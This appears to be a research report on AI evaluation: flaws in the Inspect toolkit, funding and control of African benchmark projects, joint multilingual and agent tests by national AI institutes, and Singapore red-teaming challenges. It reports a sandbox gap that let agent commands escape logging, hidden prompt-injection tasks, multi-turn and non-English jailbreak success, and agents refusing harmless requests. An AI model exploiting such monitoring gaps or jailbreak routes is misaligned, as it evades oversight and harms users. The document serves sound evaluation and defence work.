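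The remedy is fairly simple for tests run in Inspect, because its logs can already hold the questions, answers, targets and scores. Testers mostly need to keep and publish the logs. Abbas and colleagues suggest a shared database of trusted logs, which would also save organisations from paying for the same runs twice. *Every Eval Ever* offers a common format and a public collection for results. However, test questions in published logs can end up in models' training data, and logs from a weapons test could help an attacker. Testers could share such logs privately with auditors.

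### When everyone shares the same mistake

Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection can become a single point of failure and spread its errors across the field. It could also lead researchers to neglect abilities that the collection doesn't cover. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026), which lists every change to Inspect, shows that such errors do occur. In October 2026 the developers fixed two scorers that gave full marks whenever simplifying the text, for instance by removing punctuation, left the target answer blank. Later that month they fixed a fault in which blank options in a multiple-choice question shifted the letters of the answers.

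Such questions are probably rare, so the effect on most scores should have been small, but no one has published a count of the affected results. Anyone who used those scorers on such questions would have got the same wrong marks, so a second team using Inspect would have appeared to confirm the first team's result.

Faults in the sandbox may be more serious. The October updates also closed a gap that had let an agent's commands escape recording and output checks. If an agent had exploited it, a tester reading the log would have missed part of what the agent did. METR, Apollo Research and several governments build on Inspect, so the gap could have affected all of them.

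However, the developers described these faults publicly. A private testing program can have the same errors, and people outside the organisation usually cannot look for them. When somebody corrects Inspect, every user can install the correction, whereas 20 organisations with their own programs would each have to find their own mistakes. Users still have to update and work out whether their old scores need correcting, which takes some effort because the developers released 11 versions in October alone.

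Finding a fault is also easier than getting it fixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) shows that Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection and accepts code only from people it has approved. Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs as evidence. This is a reasonable way to protect widely used software from careless or malicious changes, but it makes corrections depend on a small team's time. If that team refused a correction or ran out of money, others with the staff to maintain the code could copy it and carry on.

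A shared toolkit seems worth the risk as long as it isn't the only one. The gap in GPT-4o's AgentDojo results came to light because there were two versions of the test. If everyone had used Inspect's version, the 31.4% figure would have seemed settled. Evaluators can do most of their work in Inspect and save money by sharing its code, but when a score could decide whether a company releases a model, a second team should repeat the test with separately written software.

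## African evaluation projects and the barriers they face

Inspect is free, but querying commercial models with it costs money. When researchers used it in 2024 to test models in six African languages, they received credits for the requests from OpenAI, whose models were among those tested. Adan and colleagues studied twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa to see how much control such arrangements leave to the evaluators. African institutions and networks led eight of the projects, and institutions elsewhere led four.

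### Who controlled the twelve projects

The researchers described each project along four dimensions. "Power" covers who had authority over the design and who had authority over the infrastructure. "Access" covers the terms on which evaluators got their resources, and for how long. "Adequacy" covers whether the test was rigorous enough and suited the people it concerned. "Independence" covers how far the evaluators could work, publish and continue without anyone's approval.

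Evaluators sometimes also control only part of a test's design. Kenyan officials, for example, wrote fraud tasks for an international test of AI agents, but other countries' institutes set the scoring rules.

Three researchers coded the projects from public documents and sorted them into three types. In "extractive collaboration" projects, Africans supply data or labour while others control the test and its resources. In "dependent innovation" projects, Africans lead the design but don't control the resources. In "constrained independence" projects, they lead the design and control at least some of the resources, but lack the means to expand or continue them.

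| Type | Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | International test of chatbots in ten languages | Outside | Outside | None |
| Extractive | Kenya's part in the agent test | Shared | Outside | Minimal |
| Extractive | Georgia Tech study of medical models and herbal remedies | Outside | Outside | Not assessed |
| Extractive | Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound software | Outside | Outside | Not assessed |
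| Dependent | Uhura | African-led | Outside | Partial |
| Dependent | IrokoBench | African-led | Outside | Partial |
| Dependent | AfroBench | African-led | Outside | Partial |
| Dependent | Critique of an OpenAI medical benchmark by Qhala, a Kenyan group | African-led | None used | Critique only |
| Dependent | Rwandan review of AI in universities | African-led | None used | Analysis only |
| Constrained | InkubaLM, a language model from Lelapa AI in South Africa | African-led | Partial | Partial |
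| Constrained | Sunbird AI's speech study | African-led | African-led | High |
| Constrained | SAfriSenti | African-led | African-led | High |

Teams with authority only over design never scored above partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly build in this result, but the definitions seem to account for more of it than that. They defined partial independence as controlling design and publication while relying on infrastructure that somebody else can withdraw, so a team without authority over infrastructure could not have scored "high", however freely it worked.

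The coding is also inconsistent. Under the stated rule, free credits from a company count as partial infrastructure authority, and the researchers coded Lelapa's Microsoft credits that way. Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench also relied on credits, but the researchers coded their infrastructure as wholly outside. If they had applied the rule evenly, all three would have joined Lelapa under constrained independence, and the only "dependent" projects left would be two that never ran a model. There may be a good reason for the difference, though the rule doesn't include it. Lelapa used its credits to train a model that it then owned, while the other teams sent many of their requests to models that companies could withdraw.

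The framework is more useful for working out what a project lacked. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for the Barcelona study, and ten co-authors from African institutions got credit for collecting images. To have a say in the study, the hospitals needed a role in its design and analysis. Donated computers would not have given them one, since the Spanish team trained its model on a single ordinary graphics card.

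### What the language benchmarks found

*Uhura* is the African-led benchmark closest to a safety test. To build it, Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) had professional translators put two English tests into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. One contains science questions from school exams. The other, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common false beliefs about health, law, politics and other subjects. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with the scores for the African languages averaged over all six.

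| Model | Science, English | Science, African | Truthfulness, English | Truthfulness, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 99.5 | 92.4 | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 77.0 | 80.4 | 58.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.9 | 73.8 | 84.4 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7 | 40.3 | 75.6 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95.0 | 42.9 | 73.6 | 43.5 |

The two open-weight models, Llama and Gemma, did much worse than the others in African languages. The team tested them with different software from the other models, which can change scores, but Gemma matched GPT-4o in English science, so software probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Contamination may have widened the gap between English and African languages, because both English tests had been public for at least two years. All these models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

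OpenAI gave credits and also paid for work on the datasets. Three of the 14 authors worked there, and the paper acknowledges discussions with other OpenAI staff that helped to shape the research. Five authors belonged to Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers on African languages. Adan and colleagues call the design "African-led", which therefore seems generous. An OpenAI model came first, but the paper also reported a weakness in the sponsor's own GPT-4o, which was 22 points less truthful in African languages than in English. Anyone can download the questions to check the results.

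*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) covers 17 African languages with human-translated tests of logic, mathematics and general knowledge. GPT-4o averaged 59.0% in the African languages, 78.1% in French and 86.9% in English. Its scores varied widely among the African languages. On primary-school mathematics problems, it scored 78.8% in Swahili, five points below its English score, but 8.8% in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo.

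*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023; later updated with models from 2024) combined 22 datasets to cover 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task. On a smaller version with 14 African languages, GPT-4o averaged 66.0%, against 85.1% in English. Where training data existed, smaller models trained for one task beat the best general-purpose model by about 11.5 points on average. In detecting hate speech, the specialised model scored 77.2 and GPT-4o 63.5. A social network that moderated posts in these languages with a general-purpose chatbot might therefore do worse than one that trained its own filter.

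Coverage of 64 languages is also thinner than it sounds, because 60% of them appear in fewer than five of the datasets.

### Two projects that needed no company's permission

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how many hours of recordings it takes to train a model to transcribe an African language (Akera, Nafula and colleagues, 2025, *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*). Sunbird adapted Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech model, to Kinyarwanda. Before this training, Whisper's word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript) was 44.4%. Training on 50 hours of recordings reduced it to 12.5%, and training on about 1,400 hours reduced it to 7.1%. The test recordings had little background noise, so errors would probably be more common on a phone call.

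More data isn't always enough. The average error rate in Kikuyu was still 30.3% after training on 270 hours of data. The team checked the samples with the most errors and found that 38.6% had noisy or unclear reference transcripts, so some of the apparent errors may have been the transcribers' mistakes.

The SAfriSenti project tested whether models could classify tweets as positive, neutral or negative in five South African languages. Mabokela, Primus and Celik (2025) assembled 115,994 tweets in *Advancing sentiment analysis for low-resourced african languages using pre-trained language models*. For isiZulu and isiXhosa, software first labelled tweets by their emojis and emotional words, then unpaid native speakers checked and corrected the labels. Combining two models gave the best results. The average F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was above 77% for isiZulu and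 isiXhosa and above 63% for Sepedi, Setswana and Sesotho.

The table shows who paid for the five projects and whose machines they used.

| Project | Money and credits | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Uhura | OpenAI; a German ministry supported one author | Model companies' machines for the commercial models |
| IrokoBench | A Lacuna Fund grant; a Cohere grant; credits from Oracle, OpenAI and Google | Mostly companies' machines |
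| AfroBench | Canadian research funds and Microsoft; credits from Google and OpenAI | OpenAI's, Google's and a hosting company's, plus local processors |
| Sunbird | A Hewlett Foundation grant | High-end processors whose owner neither Sunbird nor Adan's team names |
| SAfriSenti | No specific funding | The team's own computer, plus rented Google and Amazon services |

Sunbird and SAfriSenti were the only projects rated "high" for independence. But both teams mainly tested models they had adapted themselves, so nobody could refuse them access. Their work shows that African teams can do careful evaluations without a company's approval, but it doesn't show that the same teams could check a commercial chatbot. SAfriSenti still depended on Twitter for its data, collecting tweets through the company's academic service between late 2021 and early 2023, before changes to the platform took effect.

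### Computing power, expiring credits and dollar prices

Few African developers have the processors that AI research usually needs. An essay from the American think tank Brookings cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, in which 1% had such processors on site and 4% paid to use them online. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free services with awkward limits. The figures are from early 2025 or earlier.

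Unreliable electricity makes long computing jobs harder. According to the essay, countries in sub-Saharan Africa have 87 blackouts a year on average. If blackouts came at random, a job of about 21 hours, the length of Sunbird's longest training run, would have roughly a one in five chance of being interrupted. Saving progress regularly would limit the work lost. Adan and colleagues put Sunbird's total at about 20 processor-hours, but the training times in Sunbird's paper add up to about 86, which is still modest for a useful speech system.

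For anyone testing commercial models, the fees for sending requests matter more than owning a processor. Ojo's team needed about $2,500 each for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus $1,200 for a service that runs open-weight models, and these costs limited which models it could include. Even with OpenAI's support, Bayes and colleagues left o1-preview out of a follow-up experiment because it was too expensive. Ojo's team made a smaller version of AfroBench so that others could afford to run it, but it covers only 14 of the 64 languages.

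Translation is also expensive, but evaluators pay for it only once, while they pay running costs again for every new model. IrokoBench paid $355.86 per language in Nigeria and $549.78 in South Africa to translate 1,020 examples from its logic test. At those rates, translating them into 15 languages would cost between about $5,300 and $8,200, similar to what AfroBench spent on running models.

Free credits cover those costs only for a while. Adan and colleagues checked the terms of the programmes African teams had used, and none offered long-term access that renewed automatically. Teams must reapply, often to several companies, and can't be sure they will be able to test next year's models. None of the commercial programmes had public rules on what researchers may publish. A team hoping for more credits could judge a company's models leniently, although Adan and colleagues document no case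 of this.

Language raises the bill further. Companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and the software that splits text into tokens often breaks up languages that were rare in its training data into more pieces. The cost of a test is

*requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)*

Adan and colleagues cite research that found that speakers of low-resource languages pay more for the same useful output, and that swings in exchange rates add to the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has 1,000 questions in each of 20 languages and asks a model each question in five ways, making 100,000 requests. The model's provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each question took 200 tokens and each answer 600, as they would in English, the test would cost $640. If the team's languages need 2.5 times as many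 tokens, it costs $1,600. If the local currency then loses 20% of its value against the dollar, the team needs as much local money as $2,000 would have cost before, or just over three times the original bill.

### Foreign assumptions and thin safety data

Translating an English test lets researchers compare languages on the same questions, but it also carries over the assumptions of the people who wrote them. Uhura's translators had to deal with questions about what happens if you fly the US flag at night and where the British slang word "chav" comes from. They also flagged "Is it true that Africa is the country with the most poverty?" o1-preview answered the flag question incorrectly in Swahili, but that error is very weak evidence of whether the model would mislead someone in Kenya or Tanzania.

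Adelani's team reduced the problem by choosing five subjects that it considered culturally neutral, such as geography and international law. But this left out medicine and most of law, where a wrong answer could do serious harm. The team had a practical reason to avoid technical subjects, since many African countries teach them only in English or French and translators may lack the words.

Writing tests locally, as Tattle did in Hindi for AILuminate, avoids these problems but makes results harder to compare. A sensible compromise would be to keep some translated questions for comparison and add local ones about the harms people there face.

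Evaluators also have little safety data to build on. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets for their actual content in Hausa, Swahili and French. None had material originally written in Hausa or Swahili on self-harm or sexual content. Nearly all the native material came from Twitter. One Hausa project advertised 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder meant to hold them did not exist. Another described 986 Hausa prompts but had released only 300. The largest Swahili collection, with 101,014 labelled items, was a relabelling of three collections already counted in the audit.

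Translation quality also varied between languages in one project, which used the same process for its two African languages. Its translated safety policies scored 93 out of 100 for quality in Swahili but 66 in Hausa, below the project's own minimum.

It is less clear how much these gaps harm users. Onuoha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. Researchers who repeated the work in 2026 found that companies had largely fixed this for single requests, but that attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time in low-resource languages. Onuoha's team suspects that sparse data let this weakness persist. They may be right, but PRISM Eval's attacks for AILuminate also worked far better over several steps, so part of the weakness is probably not specific to African languages. A fair comparison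 would require running the same attacks in English.

Automated judges also make more mistakes in some languages, so small teams can't safely use them to save money. On one set of Hausa prompts, a judge agreed with people only 69.4% of the time. In the international test of ten languages, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15.0% of cases in Telugu, an Indian language, and 18.9% in Japanese. Japan is rich and Japanese has plenty of digital text, so more money and data may not be enough to solve this. Adan and colleagues have not yet applied their framework to individual projects in Asia or Latin America. Doing so would show how many of the other barriers are particular to Africa.

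*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, 2026) sorts languages into four levels of readiness for safety work, based on available data, national AI policy, results on existing benchmarks and number of speakers. The levels could help funders decide where to start, and whether to write a safety test for a language or collect basic text first. But if funders always start with the languages that are most ready, those that models handle worst could wait the longest.

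### Whether open models level the field

African teams usually test a model after its public release. None of the five benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied documents access to an unreleased model or to the inner workings of a proprietary one. Uhura, which they classed as a safety test, evaluated a version of o1-preview dated 12 September 2024 and came out in December. Its findings could influence later models but not the decision to release that one. A developer could run Uhura's public questions before release, but its licence allows only research and non-commercial use, which might discourage companies.

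The Brookings essay concludes that open access to models cannot by itself put African safety researchers on an equal footing. Developers still decide what to share and with whom. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher interviewed for the essay, said he had met with scepticism when he asked for access to models. Researchers also need computing power, electricity and internet connections. High costs and strict visa rules can keep them away from the international networks where others share their work.

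The essay's definition of open access includes both downloadable models and paid access to models on a company's servers, which weakens its argument about dependence. Researchers who have downloaded a model can keep using it even if the company cuts off access to its servers. Sunbird and SAfriSenti, the two most independent projects in Adan's study, both built on downloadable models. Such models therefore seem to give small teams more freedom.

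Open models still cost money to evaluate, and Ojo's team paid a hosting company to run the larger ones. They also don't give researchers access to the products that many people use. Even a careful study of Gemma in Yoruba can't show how GPT-4o behaves in Yoruba, and the two models' scores in African languages were far apart.

The essay suggests that African researchers should develop expertise that companies lack, such as testing models in many languages, and offer it in return for access. The Swahili and Hausa results show that companies need this help. But a developer that can choose its evaluators can also drop them after an unwelcome report. Researchers would be better protected if the contract gave them the right to publish and to test later versions, and if several teams negotiated together so that a company couldn't pick the most accommodating one.

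## Joint testing by national AI institutes

Governments can also combine their evaluation teams. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together their public bodies that test advanced AI. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

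The members have published three joint exercises, all from before the renaming. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test models together, so the results are more informative about testing than about whether any particular model is safe.

### One model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same two public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that both benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. That didn't matter much, because the institutes wanted to see whether three teams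 would get the same result.

| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score) | Approach to the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning |

The institutes shared their code and logs to find out why the mathematics scores differed. Their programs used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text and set different limits on the text's length. These differences had lowered Singapore's score by more than six points.

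The scores differed because the American team had spent more time improving its instructions, not because either team made a mistake. The American score was probably closer to the best the model could do, while the British score was closer to what a user would get from a plain request. Either can be the right thing to measure, but the choice matters if a score has consequences. If a regulation had set a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

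The American institute also tested Llama's general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in the other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to help with this kind of testing.

### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

The next exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, used those native speakers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

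The institutes used up to 699 prompts per language: 400 from AILuminate, 48 from a Japanese safety dataset and 251 from a Meta test of attacks meant to override a model's instructions. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Members translated the prompts themselves or corrected machine translations. Singapore's institute ran the tests on its Moonshot software. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not. Human annotators then rated the same answers, and the human rating was final when the two differed.

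On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models were usually a little less safe in other languages than in English, by at most 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Privacy was a surprising exception, because both models did worse in English than in some other languages, by up to about 14 points.

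The automated judge was much more reliable in some languages than in others.

| Language | Answers on which the judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

When most answers are acceptable, a judge can have a fairly low rate of disagreement with people even if it can't tell good answers from bad ones. People accepted about 79% of answers across both models, so a judge that approved everything would have disagreed with them about 21% of the time. The actual judge's disagreement rate in Japanese was 18.9%, which is not much better, although the share of acceptable answers in Japanese may have differed from the average.

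The judge erred most often when an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged an invasion of the man's privacy. A judge that makes this mistake will overrate models that have learned to sound cautious.

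The human verdicts weren't perfect either. Most languages had few annotators, and some people changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Translation also made some questions invalid. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's annotators pointed out the copyright had expired there in 2016.

The UK led the cybersecurity half of the exercise, in which its institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a French government benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports "over 130,000 cybersecurity related prompts", but according to a footnote these were 13,000 prompts run ten times each. The summary gives no success rates for either benchmark.

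### Agents, fraud and hacking

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two sets of tests. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking.

For the fraud and leak tests, members put together 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Most came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones. The agents used simulated tools, so nobody lost any money. The tasks put an agent in one of three situations:

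- **A harmful request:** the user asks for something like another person's chat history, and the agent should refuse.
- **A hidden attack:** the user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains an attacker's instructions. The agent should do the job and ignore them.
- **A hidden risk:** the user asks for something harmless that could go wrong, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent should leave out the password or ask what to do.

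The network tested a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one, but did not name them. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%, from 14% to 35%.

These rates are low partly because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not operate the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in this way. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The smaller model's pass rate on the leak tasks was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's annotators found that the agents often tried to follow harmful instructions in Farsi but couldn't use the tools well enough to finish. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. France's institute therefore recommended reporting a separate pass rate for each situation.

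Two automated judges assessed the agents, and both were less reliable than the judge in the language test. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In most categories, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. People passed only about 35% of runs, so a judge that failed every run would have disagreed with them about as often as the second judge did in its worst languages.

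The judges were usually too lenient. When an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, they classified the request as harmless. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. The judges' instructions may have made their judgments worse by requiring them to identify which of the three situations applied, although the testers already knew. France's institute wrote a version of the instructions without this step.

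Translation caused further trouble because members had to translate software as well as text. Sometimes they changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, and the tool stopped working. Kenya's tasks mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, which the Hindi translators replaced with Airtel Money. This made the tasks more realistic for Indian users, but the Hindi and Swahili versions were no longer quite the same test.

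In the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams took more account of chance by giving two open-weight models ten attempts at each task. They used Cybench and 79 easier tasks from a benchmark called Intercode. The models succeeded in about 57% and 68% of attempts on Intercode, but in only 8% and 11% on Cybench. On roughly half of the Intercode tasks, the same model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

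That last result is a reason to distrust small differences in the fraud and leak tests, where each agent tried each task only once. Even without this problem, a pass rate near 50% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The 10-point gap between the larger model's results in English and Farsi could therefore be partly or entirely due to chance.

Some hacking tasks were also faulty. A keyword search found signs of a problem with the test environment, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A better model might have found the right file anyway, but the mistake still made these models seem less capable than they were.

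Seah and colleagues mistakenly swapped Models E and F in their list of key findings. Their analysis shows that Model E did worse as the testers raised its temperature setting, while Model F hardly changed. Readers can tell which version is right only because the report also includes the detailed results.

### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to classify what each institute did in the three exercises. They distinguished between design and infrastructure, as they did for African projects. The figures in the table are numbers of exercises.

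| Institute | Had a recorded role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| US | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's role grew over time. It annotated and analysed the Swahili answers in the language test, and in the agent test it also wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and helped analyse the hacking records. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Three other institutes that didn't lead the agent test also designed new parts of it, and all three ran models.

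Canada similarly translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, with no record of running a model. Since Canada is rich, a lack of money can't fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues caution that the records can't show whether either institute chose its role or had no alternative. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing record doesn't prove that an institute did nothing.

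The coding also depends on which document one accepts. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* lists Japan, the UK and Singapore as leaders of the agent test, but Adan and colleagues coded Japan as an ordinary contributor that ran no models. If the Australian page is right, one of the test's leaders ran no models.

Adan and colleagues also observe that the scoring tools worked worst in the languages of the participants with the least control over those tools. This is true of Swahili in the agent test. In the language test, however, the judge did fairly well in Swahili and was least reliable in Japanese, although Japan had helped to lead the exercise. It seems more likely that the judges' weaknesses depend on the model and the task as well as the language, and that nobody can predict them without checking.

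There is a good case for letting one institute run everything. After the pilot, members saved a lot of time on the hacking tests by agreeing on software and instructions in advance. But a shared set-up can hide mistakes, as with Inspect, and members found the error in Singapore's mathematics score only because three teams had run the same test separately. Australia and Japan kept some of this protection in the language test by repeating the Mandarin and Japanese runs themselves. Other members could do the same with a small random sample of prompts in their own languages, which would take little work and give institutes like Kenya's some practice at running models.

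### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Singapore had already tried a different way of sharing the testing. In November and December 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in AI models. Only three of the nine (Japan, Singapore and South Korea) belong to the network. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes the results.

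Participants in the challenge questioned the models directly and could ask follow-up questions, whereas Kenya's annotators had judged answers that Singapore collected for them. Before the event, experts from each country also helped decide what to look for by choosing the three kinds of bias that worried them most. India's experts added caste to the organisers' list, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

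Fifty-four experts took part in person and 308 people joined online. They tested Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION without knowing which was which. Participants in the first event submitted 2,209 answers as biased, and trained human annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Flattering questions were particularly effective at drawing out biased answers. For example, a model would name the Korean province with the prettiest people, though it might have refused to name the one with the ugliest.

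Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted answers, and English prompts produced 30.6%. These shares don't show how often prompts in each language succeeded, and IMDA acknowledges that people may simply have written better prompts in their own language. IMDA also reports that 86.1% of the accepted answers needed only one prompt. But the scoring gave participants a reason to prefer single prompts, which the organisers chose to reward because they are easier to turn into a benchmark later.

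The challenge gave participants more say than the network's exercises gave most members, but only for a short time. Participants used Humane Intelligence's platform and could not count on access to it afterwards. The method was also labour-intensive, because people wrote the prompts and judged every answer. IMDA planned to use the data to build automated tests, which would bring back the problem of unreliable judges.

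A second challenge in 2026 avoided that problem by asking participants to extract secret text from simulated apps. An app either reveals the secret or doesn't, so nobody needs to interpret the result. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 countries took part, and the French and South Korean institutes sent observers. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract the secret from an app in English, but only one simple question to extract it from the same app in Khmer. This is a single case, and IMDA has promised a full report.

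### Advice and materials for other evaluators

In July 2026 the network published its first guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Much of its advice addresses problems that members had run into themselves:

- Compare an automated judge's verdicts with those of people on a representative sample, and consider using several judges.
- Keep the full logs of both the model and the judge, and record the model version, its provider and all the settings.
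- Start with a small run to catch faults, and read the records of failed attempts.
- Turn off internet access unless the test needs it, so that the model can't look up the answers.
- Keep questions or answers private where possible to reduce contamination.

The guide also warns evaluators not to adjust their instructions on the same questions used for the final score. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for early experiments, then using 70% to 80% for adjustments and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test. This works well for a large benchmark, but with the 156 tasks in the agent test, it would leave only about 31 to 47 for the final score, with a margin of error of 14 to 18 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters more.

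The guide is narrower than the network's experience. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results, although these caused many of the difficulties in the later exercises. It also omits perhaps the clearest lesson of the language test, that evaluators should check a judge separately in each language. A judge that was wrong about nearly a fifth of the Japanese answers could look reliable in a mostly English sample. The members know about the issue, since UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists testing across languages and cultures among their points of agreement.

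The network's members have not agreed on what evaluators with little money should do first. In a companion article, France's institute suggests working out which decision a test will inform, then running a cheap version first to see whether a fuller one is worthwhile. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will now give particular attention to agents.

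Other evaluators can reuse some of the network's materials as well as its advice. The prompts and scoring measures from the language test are in Moonshot's public repository. Vij and colleagues called the two models A and B in their results but named both elsewhere in the report, and anyone can download the models. An outsider with enough computing power could therefore repeat the test and probably work out which model did worse. The reports' guidance on translation and annotation would also help a team add another language.

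The agent test is harder to repeat, although much of its material came from public benchmarks and the American institute has published the version of Cybench that the teams used. Nobody outside the network can check the scores against the same models, because the report doesn't name them. Adan and colleagues also found no document giving Kenya the right to rerun the test or reuse its materials, even though Kenya wrote some of the tasks. The network could fix both problems with little effort by naming the models, publishing the tasks and tools, and stating in writing that every member may use them.

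## The Trusted AI Commons, a shared repository for countries with few resources

Governments outside the network of AI institutes also buy and use AI systems, often without staff who can test them. The Trusted AI Commons is meant to help by collecting tests, software and advice that anyone can use. India proposed it for the AI Impact Summit, which was held in New Delhi in February 2026 with India as host. The Commons does not seem to have opened by early December.

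### What governments agreed to

The summit's declaration describes the Commons as a "collaborative platform consolidating technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Participation is voluntary and non-binding. The endorsers only "recognize the development" of the platform and did not promise to give it money or tools, or to test anything with it. The declaration names no host or opening date.

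The idea had come up two months earlier at a meeting in Chennai. IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) lists datasets, benchmarks, software, best practices and governance protocols as possible contents for the commons. The scheduled keynote speaker was Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate. At the time, the organisers called the project an "AI Safety Commons", but Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *For People, Planet, and Progress* that the word "safety" does not appear in the declaration.

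A separate framework document sets out how the Commons would work. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes the Commons as a "federated" repository, which usually means that contributors keep their material on their own sites and a central catalogue links to it. India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and volunteers would contribute the tools. Governments could adapt whatever they chose to their own laws, and no one would check whether they did.

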